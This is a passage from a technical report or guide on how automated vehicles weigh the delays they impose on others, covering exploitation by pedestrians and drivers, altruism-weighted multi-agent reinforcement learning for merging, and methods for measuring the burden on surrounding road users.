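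A public survey would include the views of people outside the car. It could ask how many seconds a car should give up to save the driver behind ten seconds. An answer of five would mean a weight of at least 0.5. Each respondent should answer once as the passenger and once as the other driver, because people may be more generous when someone else gives up the time. Surveys about sacrificing a car's occupants in a crash are no substitute, because they provide little information about how people weigh a few seconds of delay.

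People's stated preferences may still differ from what they would accept in traffic, as the students' mistakes about their own style suggest. Experts can point out effects that a survey would miss. One expert consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* advised against unnecessary yielding that could confuse or unsettle passengers.

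### Why people may exploit a vehicle that yields

The main objection to a high weight is that people will learn to exploit it. A driver who knows that a car will make room can cut in front of it, and a pedestrian can step into its path.

Adam Millard-Ball, a professor at UC Santa Cruz, modeled crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. According to the university, his model suggests that pedestrians could act "with impunity" around cautious automated vehicles, which would slow the vehicles down in cities.

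A simple version of the reasoning needs three quantities. Let waiting cost a pedestrian $w$ seconds, let a collision be as bad for her as losing $C$ seconds, and let $q$ be the probability that the car fails to stop. Stepping out is better for her if

$$qC < w$$

If waiting takes five seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, a pedestrian should step out only if the probability $q$ that the car fails to stop is less than 1 in 200,000. If the car always stops, $q$ is zero and she has no reason to wait.

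This works only if she can recognize such a car, a condition Millard-Ball himself raises, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. Suppose half the cars are automated and always stop, human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, and she can't tell them apart. The chance that a car won't stop is then 1 in 2,000, still 100 times too high for her to step out. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly concludes that pedestrians will hesitate if they think a human is driving and cross more boldly in front of an automated vehicle.

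Lowering the courtesy weight would make the vehicle harder to exploit, but it wouldn't prevent exploitation, because any acceptable vehicle has to stop for someone already in its path. Even the selfish policy trained by Crosato and colleagues stopped for a pedestrian who ignored the vehicle. The weight matters earlier, when the vehicle decides whether to slow for someone still on the curb or for a driver who has only started to signal.

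### Evidence that people do it

Cooper and colleagues showed how quickly people can learn to exploit a cautious car. Each player and an automated car drove toward a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever car started closer had the right of way. In the control group, the automated car backed off whenever the player took the bridge first. Of 18 players, 16 forced it back or blocked it, and all 16 did so again. One wrote that since the car was "completely submissive," they did whatever helped them win. Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair. However, the players risked nothing and earned more by going first.

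Data from real roads are harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of a Waymo automated vehicle with 3,172 in front of other human drivers nearby.

| Measure | Ahead of the Waymo vehicle | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
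| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in gaps remained when the comparison included only vehicles moving at 40 to 65 km/h before the cut-in. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have learned that it brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap less risky.

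The study presents the greater speed difference as evidence of exploitation, but it seems to be evidence against it. A car that cuts in faster than the vehicle behind pulls away from it, so a short gap soon grows. The comparison at similar speeds matched the speed of the vehicle behind, not this difference. The very shortest gaps were also less common ahead of the Waymo vehicle. The study is good evidence that people leave the Waymo vehicle less room, but weaker evidence that they bully it. It also can't show whether people cut in front of the Waymo vehicle more often, because each scene had one Waymo vehicle and could have many human drivers.

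*Wait or cross?*, a 2026 paper on pedestrians and automated trucks, summarizes mixed results on how pedestrians respond to automated vehicles. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. In a French virtual-reality experiment with 60 people, participants hesitated before automated vehicles and took longer to cross. But when an automated vehicle gave way in the near lane, they accepted shorter gaps in front of the ordinary cars in the far lane. Yielding can therefore be dangerous even when nobody exploits it, and a courtesy term that counts only the pedestrian's delay would not account for this danger.

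### Making the vehicle harder to bully

Cooper and colleagues proposed a car that retaliates. It followed the right of way until a player bullied it. In the next round, it took the bridge first and drove slowly enough to limit the player's pay, honking throughout. Its plan solved

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\text{car}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{human}} \le \theta$$

where $\pi$ is the car's policy, each $V$ is that side's expected pay when the human responds as well as possible, and $\theta$ is the cap on the human's pay. With a cap of two cents, the car blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds. If the player then behaved fairly, the car went back to cooperating.

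Of the 31 players who bullied this car at least once, 14 never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group ($p=0.0016$). The honking may have contributed, since players had trouble understanding the retaliation without it.

This would be hard to justify on a road. The punished player met the same car in the next round, but a driver who cuts in may never meet that car again. Blocking a bridge also delays the car's own passengers and everyone queued behind the offender. The car's retaliation was itself bullying, because it took the bridge even in rounds when the human had priority.

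Soni and Fox instead use a threat within each encounter. In their Sequential Chicken model, the vehicle and the pedestrian approach a crossing point in small steps, and at each step both choose to go fast or slow. The vehicle becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that it won't. By the formula above, a 1-in-200,000 chance of a collision is enough to deter a pedestrian who would lose five seconds by waiting. A 5% chance of an unpleasantly close pass would also deter her if she were willing to give up 100 seconds to avoid it.

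The experiment used a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to match its low speed. The model fitted the way people became more likely to yield as they got closer. Nobody was hit, but the operator made three emergency stops. The people involved in those stops said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The experiment didn't include a comparison with a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show that the threat reduced exploitation.

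Threatening pedestrians with a collision is unacceptable even if it deters most of them from stepping out. If pedestrians stepped out in a million such encounters, a fleet that carried out the threat once in every 200,000 would hit five of them. Some would be children or people who hadn't seen the vehicle, and no threat could deter them. Close passes are less dangerous, but they frighten people, which is one of the losses the weight is supposed to prevent.

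### Staying considerate without always giving way

Some apparent exploitation may be worth accepting. Millard-Ball thinks cautious vehicles could encourage neighborhoods designed around walking. If a pedestrian saves ten seconds by making an empty car wait ten seconds, most people would probably think that was worthwhile. Exploitation becomes a problem when the car can't get anywhere, or when drivers who wait their turn keep losing out to those who don't. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes this as a social dilemma, in which cooperation makes traffic safer overall but leaves cooperative drivers open to exploitation.

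A vehicle can limit this without threatening anyone. It should always brake to avoid a collision, whoever is at fault, but it doesn't have to repeat every courtesy. Suppose ten cars are waiting to join its lane and each one it lets in delays it by two seconds. Letting in all ten would delay it by 20 seconds, while letting in one and then going would delay it by two. Measuring losses from a right-of-way baseline also helps, because a driver without priority then loses nothing when the vehicle holds its place.

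Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles keep at least two extra meters of room where another car could cut in. The extra room would give the vehicle more time to react, but it might lead more drivers to cut in, so a designer should measure both effects.

Any candidate weight should also be tested on people who meet the same vehicle many times. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the car's selfishness changed at random between attempts, so participants had little chance to learn that a particular car would yield. Players in the study by Cooper and colleagues usually needed a few rounds to learn this. A designer could give each group of participants one weight for several dozen encounters and count how often they take the vehicle's right of way. If the count keeps rising, the first remedy to try is limiting repeated courtesies, because lowering the weight would also make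 the vehicle less considerate to people who never exploited it.

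## Training several vehicles with altruism-weighted rewards

A vehicle that gives suitable weight to other people's losses may still be unable to help them by itself. In dense traffic, a merging driver may need one car to slow down while the cars ahead of it speed up, opening a gap between them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning can train several vehicles to coordinate like this by trial and error in a simulator, where each vehicle's actions affect the others. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of training with social value orientation (SVO) in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*.

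### What each vehicle observes, does and earns

Their simulated highway has four automated vehicles and 20 human drivers, and one vehicle, human or automated, has to join from a ramp. At each step, an automated vehicle goes through the same cycle:

1. It observes the position, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, their last ten maneuvers, and whether each one is automated. The automated vehicles share what they sense by radio, but not what they plan to do.
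2. It picks one of five maneuvers: change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.
3. It receives a reward that mixes its own result with those of others.
4. During training, it uses this experience to adjust a neural network that estimates how much reward each maneuver will eventually bring.

The reward uses the SVO formula, with a second angle $\theta$ to divide the vehicle's concern between other automated vehicles and human drivers:

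$$R_i = \cos\varphi\; r_i + \sin\varphi\,\big(\sin\theta\; R_i^{\text{AV}} + \cos\theta\; R_i^{\text{HV}}\big)$$

The term $r_i$ covers the vehicle's own distance, speed and smoothness. If both angles are 45 degrees, the vehicle's own reward has a weight of 0.71 and each group's total has a weight of 0.5. Because these are totals, the same angle $\varphi$ makes a vehicle more altruistic in heavy traffic than on a quiet road.

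Both group totals include a bonus for a successful merge. The human total also includes each human driver's result $u_k$, such as her speed, divided by a power of her distance $d_{ik}$ from the automated vehicle:

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k}{\eta\, d_{ik}^{\,\psi}}$$

The constant $\eta$ scales the weight given to each person, and $\psi$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. If both constants are 1, a human driving at 25 m/s adds 0.5 points to the vehicle's reward when she is 50 meters away and 2.5 points when she is 10 meters away. The vehicle can therefore earn more by driving closer to her, even though this doesn't help her. If $u_k$ measured a loss instead, the vehicle could earn more by driving away from someone it had just delayed. A designer could avoid both problems by fixing each person's weight when the encounter begins.

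The merge bonus probably outweighed this effect in the experiments, because Toghi and colleagues report that the bonus affected training about ten times as much as the other terms.

### Why learning together is unstable

Suppose two cars on the highway could each make room for a merging driver, but only one needs to. At first neither slows down, so each learns that it should. Then both slow down, which wastes time, so each learns to leave it to the other. If both keep adapting to what the other did last, they can alternate forever.

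When several vehicles learn at once, each faces a problem that researchers call non-stationarity. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that an action's chances of success stay the same over time, but they shift as the other vehicles learn. Stored experience also goes out of date, because it records how neighboring vehicles reacted under policies they no longer follow.

Toghi and colleagues let one vehicle learn for four updates while the others' networks stay frozen. They then copy its new network to all the others, and the next vehicle does the same. Freezing would break the cycle in the two-car example, since the first car would learn to slow down and the second would then find the gap already open. But because copying gives all the vehicles the same network, they can take different roles only if they observe different surroundings, as cars at different places on a highway usually do.

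### Working out whose action helped

When a merge succeeds, all the automated vehicles nearby may earn the bonus, including some that contributed nothing, which creates a credit assignment problem. If one car opened the gap by braking while another, 100 meters ahead, changed lanes for no reason, training reinforces both actions. The accidental rewards tend to average out over many simulated drives, but this takes longer with more vehicles and longer delays between an action and its effect.

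One solution is to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if only that vehicle had acted differently. An algorithm called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent), which Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, mention as a remedy, gives vehicle $i$ the credit

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big)$$

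Here $Q$ is a learned estimate of the group's future reward in situation $s$, $a$ is what all the vehicles did, and $a_{-i}$ is what every vehicle except $i$ did. The sum averages over the actions vehicle $i$ might have taken, weighted by their probabilities $\pi_i$ under its policy. Suppose a successful merge is worth one point, and its chance of success is 90% after the first car brakes but 20% on average over the actions that car might have taken. The car's credit is then 0.7. If the distant car's lane change made no difference to the chance of success, that car's credit is zero.

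COMA needs a view of the whole road during training. Toghi and colleagues avoid this by training their vehicles on local observations and rewards weighted by distance. Distance is a crude indicator of which vehicle caused an outcome, since the nearest one may have done nothing useful. The externality that Psarou and colleagues calculate for route choice is closer to COMA's comparison, but they obtain it by rerunning the simulation instead of using a learned estimate.

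### Merging and exiting the highway

The human drivers in these experiments were scripted, using the IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes. Toghi and colleagues drew the drivers' politeness from laboratory data on people's SVO. They left out starting positions from which the merge would always succeed or always fail, and they designed the scene so that no single automated vehicle could make the merge possible. Vehicles could not stop, so a driver who failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp.

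When the automated vehicles were selfish and a human was merging, most merges failed. The same was true when they cared only about one another. An automated merging vehicle took more risks and did better, but it still failed more than a third of the time among selfish vehicles. When the automated vehicles cared about both groups, one of them typically slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, while the others sped up. With a human merging, the results depended heavily on how many vehicles cooperated:

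| Altruistic vehicles | Merge failed | Drives with a crash | Average distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The two failure columns are nearly identical because a failed merge was a crash. A real driver would usually brake or stop at the end of the ramp, so 74.5% is not a forecast of the crash rate on real roads.

Valiente and colleagues added highway exits, three types of simulated human driver, and a safety check. Before each maneuver, the check estimates the time to a collision and replaces the maneuver if that time is too short.

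| Human drivers | Crashes, one altruistic vehicle | Crashes, all altruistic | Failed merges or exits, all altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 24.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 17.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conservative | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Cooperation helped most among aggressive drivers, though some of these drivers are unrealistically aggressive. They accelerate at up to 7 m/s², enough to reach 100 km/h in four seconds, and will change lanes even if the car behind them in the new lane must brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than ordinary cars can.

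When Valiente and colleagues retested the 2021 design among aggressive drivers, it crashed in 21.3% of drives, compared with 0.2% for the newer design. Both designs were altruistic, so the improvement must come from other changes, such as the new network and the safety check.

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), vehicles trained among conservative drivers did worst when tested among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on other people to yield. Training among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three types, generalized better.

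When the human drivers were conservative, the automated vehicles learned to speed up and let the humans make room for the merging car. This altruistic reward still disadvantages the most considerate drivers, as the planner by Li and colleagues does.

### Why an angle between the extremes did best

Toghi and colleagues trained many sets of vehicles at angles from 0 to 90 degrees. They chose the angle that gave the lowest average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate, and it fell between the extremes.

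Each extreme removes something the task needs, which makes this result less surprising. At 0 degrees, the vehicles get no bonus for the merge, so they have little reason to help, yet the test counts successful merges. At 90 degrees, they get nothing for their own progress or smooth driving. The experiment is good evidence that vehicles can learn to open a gap when rewarded for it. It provides little evidence of which angle would suit another road, especially since the choice of angle and the reported results came from the same merging task. The averaging also counts most failed merges twice, once as failures and once as crashes.

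*RACE-SM* tests the angle with an automated merging vehicle. It trains only one vehicle, so it avoids the instability of joint learning but can't test cooperation. The vehicle has 200 meters of merging lane beside a two-lane highway, and a quarter of the human drivers in the nearest lane are uncooperative. The part of the reward that accounts for other people is higher when the vehicle merges into the middle of a large gap and travels at least as fast as the vehicle behind it. The collision penalty is not part of the weighted sum.

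| Result in 100 merges | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges with hard braking by anyone | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Less than 10 s from hitting the car ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Follower less than 10 s from hitting the vehicle | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The paper's text assigns the 3% at 45 degrees to the follower instead of the car ahead, so that detail is uncertain. The overall pattern still makes sense, because the selfish vehicle tended to merge in front of faster cars, while the fully altruistic one protected the follower and got too close to the car ahead. The fully altruistic vehicle itself braked hard in four of its seven merges with hard braking.

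Consideration did not reduce the vehicle's merging speed in this study, since the selfish version was the slowest. But with samples this small, the difference between two and seven cases in 100 merges could easily be due to chance, and the difference between two and nine is borderline. The study also tested only three angles, so it can't show whether 30 or 60 degrees would do better than 45.

For intersections, the closest comparison is the central controller by Yan, Welschehold and colleagues. It didn't involve several vehicles learning at once, but its evaluation showed more clearly which vehicles lost time, because it reported travel times separately for each group.

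### Rewards that align individual and group interests

Another way to stabilize learning is to design the rewards around one shared score, which game theorists call a potential. When one vehicle changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by exactly as much as that vehicle's own reward. Vehicles that improve one at a time therefore can't return to an earlier combination of policies, because each improvement raises the potential.

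Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, propose building such rewards from two kinds of terms:

$$r_i = \alpha_i\, r_i^{\text{self}} + \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij}\, r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = r_{ji}$$

The first term depends only on the vehicle's own motion, for example on how far its speed is from a target. Each of the others is shared by a pair of vehicles, such as a penalty for getting too close. Both vehicles must give the shared term the same weight, since otherwise their incentives differ. The proposed potential adds up every vehicle's own terms and counts each shared term once.

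An SVO reward fits this pattern if both vehicles have the same angle, because it can be rewritten as

$$\cos\varphi\; r_1 + \sin\varphi\; r_2 = (\cos\varphi - \sin\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin\varphi\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

The last bracket is the same for both vehicles. A selfish vehicle and an altruistic one don't fit this form, because they weight the shared part differently.

The proof by Yan and Liu also assumes that when one vehicle changes its driving, the others' trajectories stay the same. One car's controls don't directly move another car, but drivers watch each other and react, which matters a great deal in merging. In the merge example, suppose each party's reward is minus its own delay. If the vehicle switches from the larger gap to cutting in, its reward rises by 2 points. The follower brakes and its reward falls by 3, so the sum of the rewards, which should serve as the potential, falls by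 1.

The conflict disappears at 45 degrees, where both parties have the same reward and that reward is a potential. At other angles, the guarantee doesn't seem to cover vehicles that react to one another, including those in Yan and Liu's experiment, where each vehicle observes the distance and relative speed of its neighbors.

Their training method still takes other vehicles into account. It uses one shared network for a merging vehicle and eight vehicles on the highway. Each vehicle's stated reward covers its own speed, comfort and safety, but training directly raises the potential, a weighted total for all nine vehicles. If the delays in the merge example were weighted equally, this method would favor the larger gap.

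Yan and Liu compared the resulting vehicle with one trained alone among IDM drivers. They also placed both in recorded traffic from Interstate 80 in California and compared them with the recorded human driver.

| Test and merging vehicle | Collisions | Average speed | Average acceleration or braking | Average smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM traffic, trained alone | 0 of 500 | 9.7 m/s | 3.0 m/s² | 14.8 m |
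| IDM traffic, trained with others | 0 of 500 | 5.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s² | 13.6 m |
| Recorded traffic, human | 0 of 100 | 7.9 m/s | 1.1 m/s² | 9.5 m |
| Recorded traffic, trained alone | 3.6 of 100 | 6.8 m/s | 1.7 m/s² | 10.5 m |
| Recorded traffic, trained with others | 0 of 100 | 7.1 m/s | 0.7 m/s² | 11.5 m |

Training with others clearly gave the merging vehicle a smoother ride, but it did not make the vehicle noticeably safer among simulated drivers who held a constant speed whatever happened. Averaged over five training runs, the two versions had 15.4 and 15.6 collisions in 500 drives.

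The vehicle trained with others was also 41% slower in IDM traffic than the one trained alone. Drivers behind it on the ramp could have lost time as a result, but the study does not report delay or braking for other drivers.

### Adapting to unfamiliar neighbors

A vehicle trained among one set of neighbors may meet others that weigh its interests differently. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, therefore train a starting policy that can adjust quickly. They sample many games, which can differ in their traffic and in the vehicles' rewards, and look for the network settings $w$ that do best after one round of learning in each:

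$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Phi_m\big(w + \eta\,\nabla \Phi_m(w)\big)\Big]$$

$\Phi_m$ is the total potential in game $m$, $\nabla \Phi_m$ is the direction that raises it fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the learning step. The best starting policy may not be the best one to drive with if it gets no further training. In simulated merges, the starting policy adapted faster than policies that had received ordinary multi-agent training.

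The method could help a developer move a fleet to a new city, but it doesn't solve the problem of a single encounter with an unfamiliar driver, because the learning step needs new driving experience and a formula for the rewards of everyone involved. On a real road, a vehicle has only a few seconds and has to guess what the other driver wants.

### Choosing routes

Self-interested learning can also fail, even by the fleet's own standards, when vehicles choose routes. Suppose ten cars make the same trip. The long road always takes 12 minutes, and the short road takes one minute for each car on it. Four cars have human drivers, who always take the short road because it is faster. A fleet operates the other six.

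| What the fleet's cars aim for | Fleet cars on the short road | Each human's time | Fleet's average time | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each minimizes its own time | 6 | 10 min | 10 min | 100 min |
| Minimize the fleet's total | 4 | 8 min | 9.3 min | 88 min |
| Minimize everyone's total | 2 | 6 min | 10 min | 84 min |
| Minimize the humans' time | 0 | 4 min | 12 min | 88 min |
| Maximize the humans' time | 6 | 10 min | 10 min | 100 min |

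The individually selfish cars get stuck in the first row. Any car that tried the long road alone would take 12 minutes instead of 10, so each learns to stay, even though the fleet would save time if two moved. In this example, the selfish fleet also delays the human drivers exactly as much as a malicious fleet would.

An externality term with a weight of 1 fixes this. The $n$th car on the short road spends $n$ minutes there and adds one minute for each of the $n-1$ others, for a total of $2n-1$ minutes. That is 11 for the sixth car and 13 for the seventh, compared with 12 on the long road, so six cars use the short road, which minimizes total travel time. Within the fleet, two cars take 6 minutes and four take 12, so passengers sent the long way might object unless the fleet rotated the assignments.

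Results are less clean on real road networks. In the Ingolstadt simulation by Psarou and colleagues, the social term removed only about a third of the time that other travelers lost. The term also has to be specific to each vehicle. If every car were rewarded for the city's average speed, one car's choice would barely change its reward, and the credit assignment problem would return.

### Who pays for the gap

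In the highway experiments, when an automated vehicle slows down to open a gap, someone loses time. Toghi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and respond that both human-driven and automated vehicles traveled farther on average when the automated ones were altruistic. That is encouraging, but some drivers can cover less distance even when the average rises. If four drivers behind the gap each cover 30 meters less, while one merging driver avoids a crash and covers 200 meters more, the average over 20 drivers rises by 4 meters. Each simulated drive also lasted only 18 seconds, too short to show whether the braking caused a jam farther back.

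The benefits may also be rare until many vehicles cooperate. Suppose a merge needs altruistic vehicles in four particular places. If half of all vehicles are altruistic and they are randomly arranged, the chance of having all four is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If only 20% are altruistic, the chance is 0.16%. Vehicles from different manufacturers would also have to cooperate without sharing a policy network, and copying one policy to every vehicle doesn't test whether they can.

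A convincing test would report results separately for each group and compare them with results from the same traffic when the automated vehicles are selfish and when human drivers replace them.

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| Driver who is merging or exiting | Delay, failed attempts, hard braking |
| Driver directly behind the vehicle that slows | Delay, hardest braking, smallest gap |
| Drivers farther back and on the ramp | Delay until traffic recovers, crashes among them |
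| Automated vehicles | Delay and braking, including for the worst-off vehicle |

The selfish vehicles should have the same safety check as the altruistic ones, so that the comparison isolates the reward. The designer should choose the angle on one set of roads and driver models and test it on another. The tests should cover several training runs and vary the share of altruistic vehicles from a few percent of traffic to most of it. At least some of the drivers behind the gap should be people in a driving simulator, since a scripted driver won't change lanes out of impatience and take the space meant for someone else.

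## Measuring the burden on surrounding road users

Once automated vehicles drive on real roads, a designer or regulator can measure how much delay, braking and detouring they impose on the people around them. Crash statistics leave out almost all of this, so someone has to collect the data separately.

### The procedure

1. Define the encounter by the situation, before looking at how it ended.
2. Choose a comparison, either the same scene with the vehicle removed or one with a human driver in its place.
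3. Measure each person's added delay, forced braking and change of path.
4. Report the results as rates, separately for each type of road user.

Researchers first have to define when an encounter begins and ends, which is easy to get wrong. A merge encounter might begin when a vehicle on the ramp is 100 meters from the end of its lane and a driver on the highway is within 100 meters behind it, and end when everyone is back to the speed of the surrounding traffic. If researchers recorded only completed cut-ins, and a vehicle waited 30 seconds at the end of the ramp before merging, the data would omit that wait and the delay to the cars queued behind it.

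Comparing traffic with and without the vehicle measures the whole burden it places on other road users, which a road-pricing scheme might need. Comparing the vehicle with a human driver in its place measures how automating the trip changes that burden, which matters more to a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace ordinary taxis. As with the baselines used inside a reward, the choice of comparison can change the result a lot.

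A person's added delay is the difference in travel time between the two cases. A forced hard brake is one that starts after the vehicle's move, exceeds a set deceleration limit such as 3 m/s², and would not have happened in the comparison case. A change of path could be a swerve, an unwanted lane change, or a pedestrian stepping back onto the curb.

| Road user | What to measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
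| Driver behind | Delay, hard braking, lane changes | Per 1,000 merges |
| Pedestrian | Waiting, stepping back, distance and speed of the closest pass | Per 1,000 crossings |
| Cyclist | Swerves into traffic, time behind a blocked bike lane | Per 1,000 encounters |
| Bus or tram passenger | Minutes lost, times the number of passengers | Per 1,000 services |
| Emergency crew | Minutes lost, staff time spent on the vehicle | Per 1,000 responses |

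### An invented comparison over 1,000 merges

Suppose researchers observe 1,000 merges by automated vehicles and 1,000 by human drivers.

| Burden on others | Automated vehicle | Human driver | Extra burden per 1,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 1.2 s | 0.8 s | 400 s |
| Merges followed by hard braking | 2% | 1% | 10 hard brakes |

Against a removed vehicle, the delay would be 1,200 seconds instead of 400, because human drivers also delay people when they merge.

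The estimate of ten extra hard brakes is uncertain because it is based on only 20 events in one group and 10 in the other. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 extra brakes per 1,000 merges. Observing 10,000 merges in each group would narrow the interval to between 7 and 13. The delay can be estimated more precisely. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the interval is roughly 140 to 660 seconds.

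To compare the delays caused by automated and human drivers, researchers need to match merges by ramp, time of day and traffic density. Suppose every merge imposes 0.5 seconds of delay in light traffic and 1.3 seconds in heavy traffic, whoever is driving. If 87.5% of the automated merges but only 37.5% of the human ones took place in heavy traffic, the average delay would be 1.2 seconds for automated merges and 0.8 seconds for human ones, even though the vehicles behaved identically. Collecting more merges in the same proportions would not remove this difference.

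The mean also doesn't show how the delay is spread across drivers. An extra 400 seconds among 1,000 drivers could be 0.4 seconds each, which nobody would notice, or 40 seconds for each of ten drivers. Reporting the worst 1% of delays alongside the mean would distinguish the two cases.

### Re-simulating the scene without the vehicle

Nobody can observe the same merge twice, once with the automated vehicle and once without it. One way around this is to simulate traffic with and without the vehicle, as Psarou and colleagues did for route choice. Sagheb and colleagues list this method among existing measures of a robot's influence. For a recorded merge, it could work like this:

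1. Rebuild the scene in a simulator, with a reactive model for every other road user.
2. Run it with the automated vehicle on its recorded path.
3. Run it again without the vehicle, keeping everyone else's starting position and desired speed the same.
4. Subtract each person's travel time and hardest braking in the second run from those in the first.

The recording already shows what happened with the vehicle there, but the first run is needed to keep the simulator's error from being counted as delay. Suppose the follower took 20.0 seconds to cover the stretch in the recording, 19.4 in the first run and 18.6 in the second. The two runs differ by 0.8 seconds, which is the estimated delay. Comparing the recording with the second run would give 1.4 seconds, of which 0.6 is the simulator's error.

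The method misses whatever the driver models leave out. An IDM car responds only to the car directly ahead, so it cannot represent a driver who backs away from a robotaxi in the next lane, or one who has learned to tailgate it. Models of this kind also don't measure how frightened a driver is. A ten-second scene is far too short for a jam to develop behind the merge.

Removing the vehicle also removes its passenger's trip, which would probably have been made in another car. Researchers can insert a simulated human driver instead, but the result then also depends on how that driver is modeled. They can check the simulator by running it on recordings in which nobody merged. If it delays the following vehicles by half a second even then, it can't reliably measure a difference of 0.4 seconds.

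### Comparing two forecasts for the same driver

The second measure requires a model that predicts the probabilities of another driver's possible paths. Researchers run the model twice for the same moment, once with only the scene so far and once with the automated vehicle's plan added. Sagheb and colleagues credit a measure based on diverging trajectories to Tolstaya and others (2021).

| Follower's path | Her delay | Probability without the plan | Probability with the plan |
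|---|---|---|---|
| Holds her speed | 0 s | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Eases off | 1 s | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Brakes hard | 4 s | 0 | 0.2 |

The plan raises her expected delay by 0.9 seconds, from 0.2 to 1.1, and her chance of braking hard by 20 percentage points. A general measure of the difference between the forecasts with and without the plan would not show whether the change was good or bad for her. The courtesy reward based on changes in behavior has the same weakness.

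Comparing forecasts made with and without the automated vehicle's plan takes much less computing than a full simulation, and a vehicle could do it while driving. But the forecast made without the plan still includes the car on the ramp and accounts for what such cars usually do. If the automated vehicle always cuts in, the model predicts that the follower will brake even without the plan, and the difference between the forecasts shrinks toward zero. The measure would therefore give a vehicle that habitually cuts in a better result than one that rarely does.

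The difference between the forecasts can also include braking that the vehicle did not cause. Suppose the vehicle plans to slow for a queue ahead, and the follower will slow for the same queue. A model trained on recordings may have learned that the two vehicles slow together, and the difference would then include the follower's braking even though the queue caused it. The forecasts seem better suited to flagging encounters for closer study than to producing the final figure.

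### Vehicles hit from behind

Rear-end crashes are the most discussed sign that automated vehicles surprise the people around them. According to a figure from 2018, another vehicle ran into the back of the automated one in 57% of crashes. That figure describes the test fleets of the time, and a share of crashes does not measure burden. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them hits from behind, while automated vehicles have 42 crashes, 24 of them hits from behind. The automated vehicles are hit from behind less often, even though such hits make up 57% of their crashes, compared with 30% for human drivers.

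A more recent figure has the same problem. According to Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes recorded over four years involving robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Experts suggested driver confusion and sudden braking as causes, and Waymo disputes that its vehicles are more prone to such crashes. A driver who hits an empty car may also flee because nobody is there to stop her. Without the miles driven and the share of ordinary Phoenix crashes in which someone flees, the figure is weak evidence that the vehicles drive badly.

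Human drivers seem to treat automated vehicles differently. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cutting in left about two meters less room for a Waymo vehicle than for a human driver. Sagheb and colleagues cite work suggesting that people have new expectations about how closely they can follow other vehicles and hold automated cars more responsible for avoiding incidents. If people follow a robotaxi more closely because they trust it, some rear-end crashes would result from that choice rather than from the robotaxi's braking.

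Each time an automated vehicle brakes hard, researchers could record whether there was anything to brake for and how closely the next car was following. They could then use unnecessary hard brakes per 1,000 miles as a measure of burden, and a company could compare its vehicles' rate with that of human drivers on the same streets.

### Blocked streets and transit

The best-documented blockage began on December 20, 2025, when a power failure darkened a third of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives these figures from a city hearing and from Waymo:

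- More than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled for at least two minutes.
- Waymo's own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 of them, and first responders had to move two more by hand.
- The vehicles crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident.

The stalled vehicles stood still for at least 50 hours in total, but the delay to other people depends on where each one stopped. A car in a single-lane street holds up everyone behind it, whereas a car at the curb delays nobody. Human drivers also slow down at dark signals, so human-driven cars in the same places would have caused some delay too.

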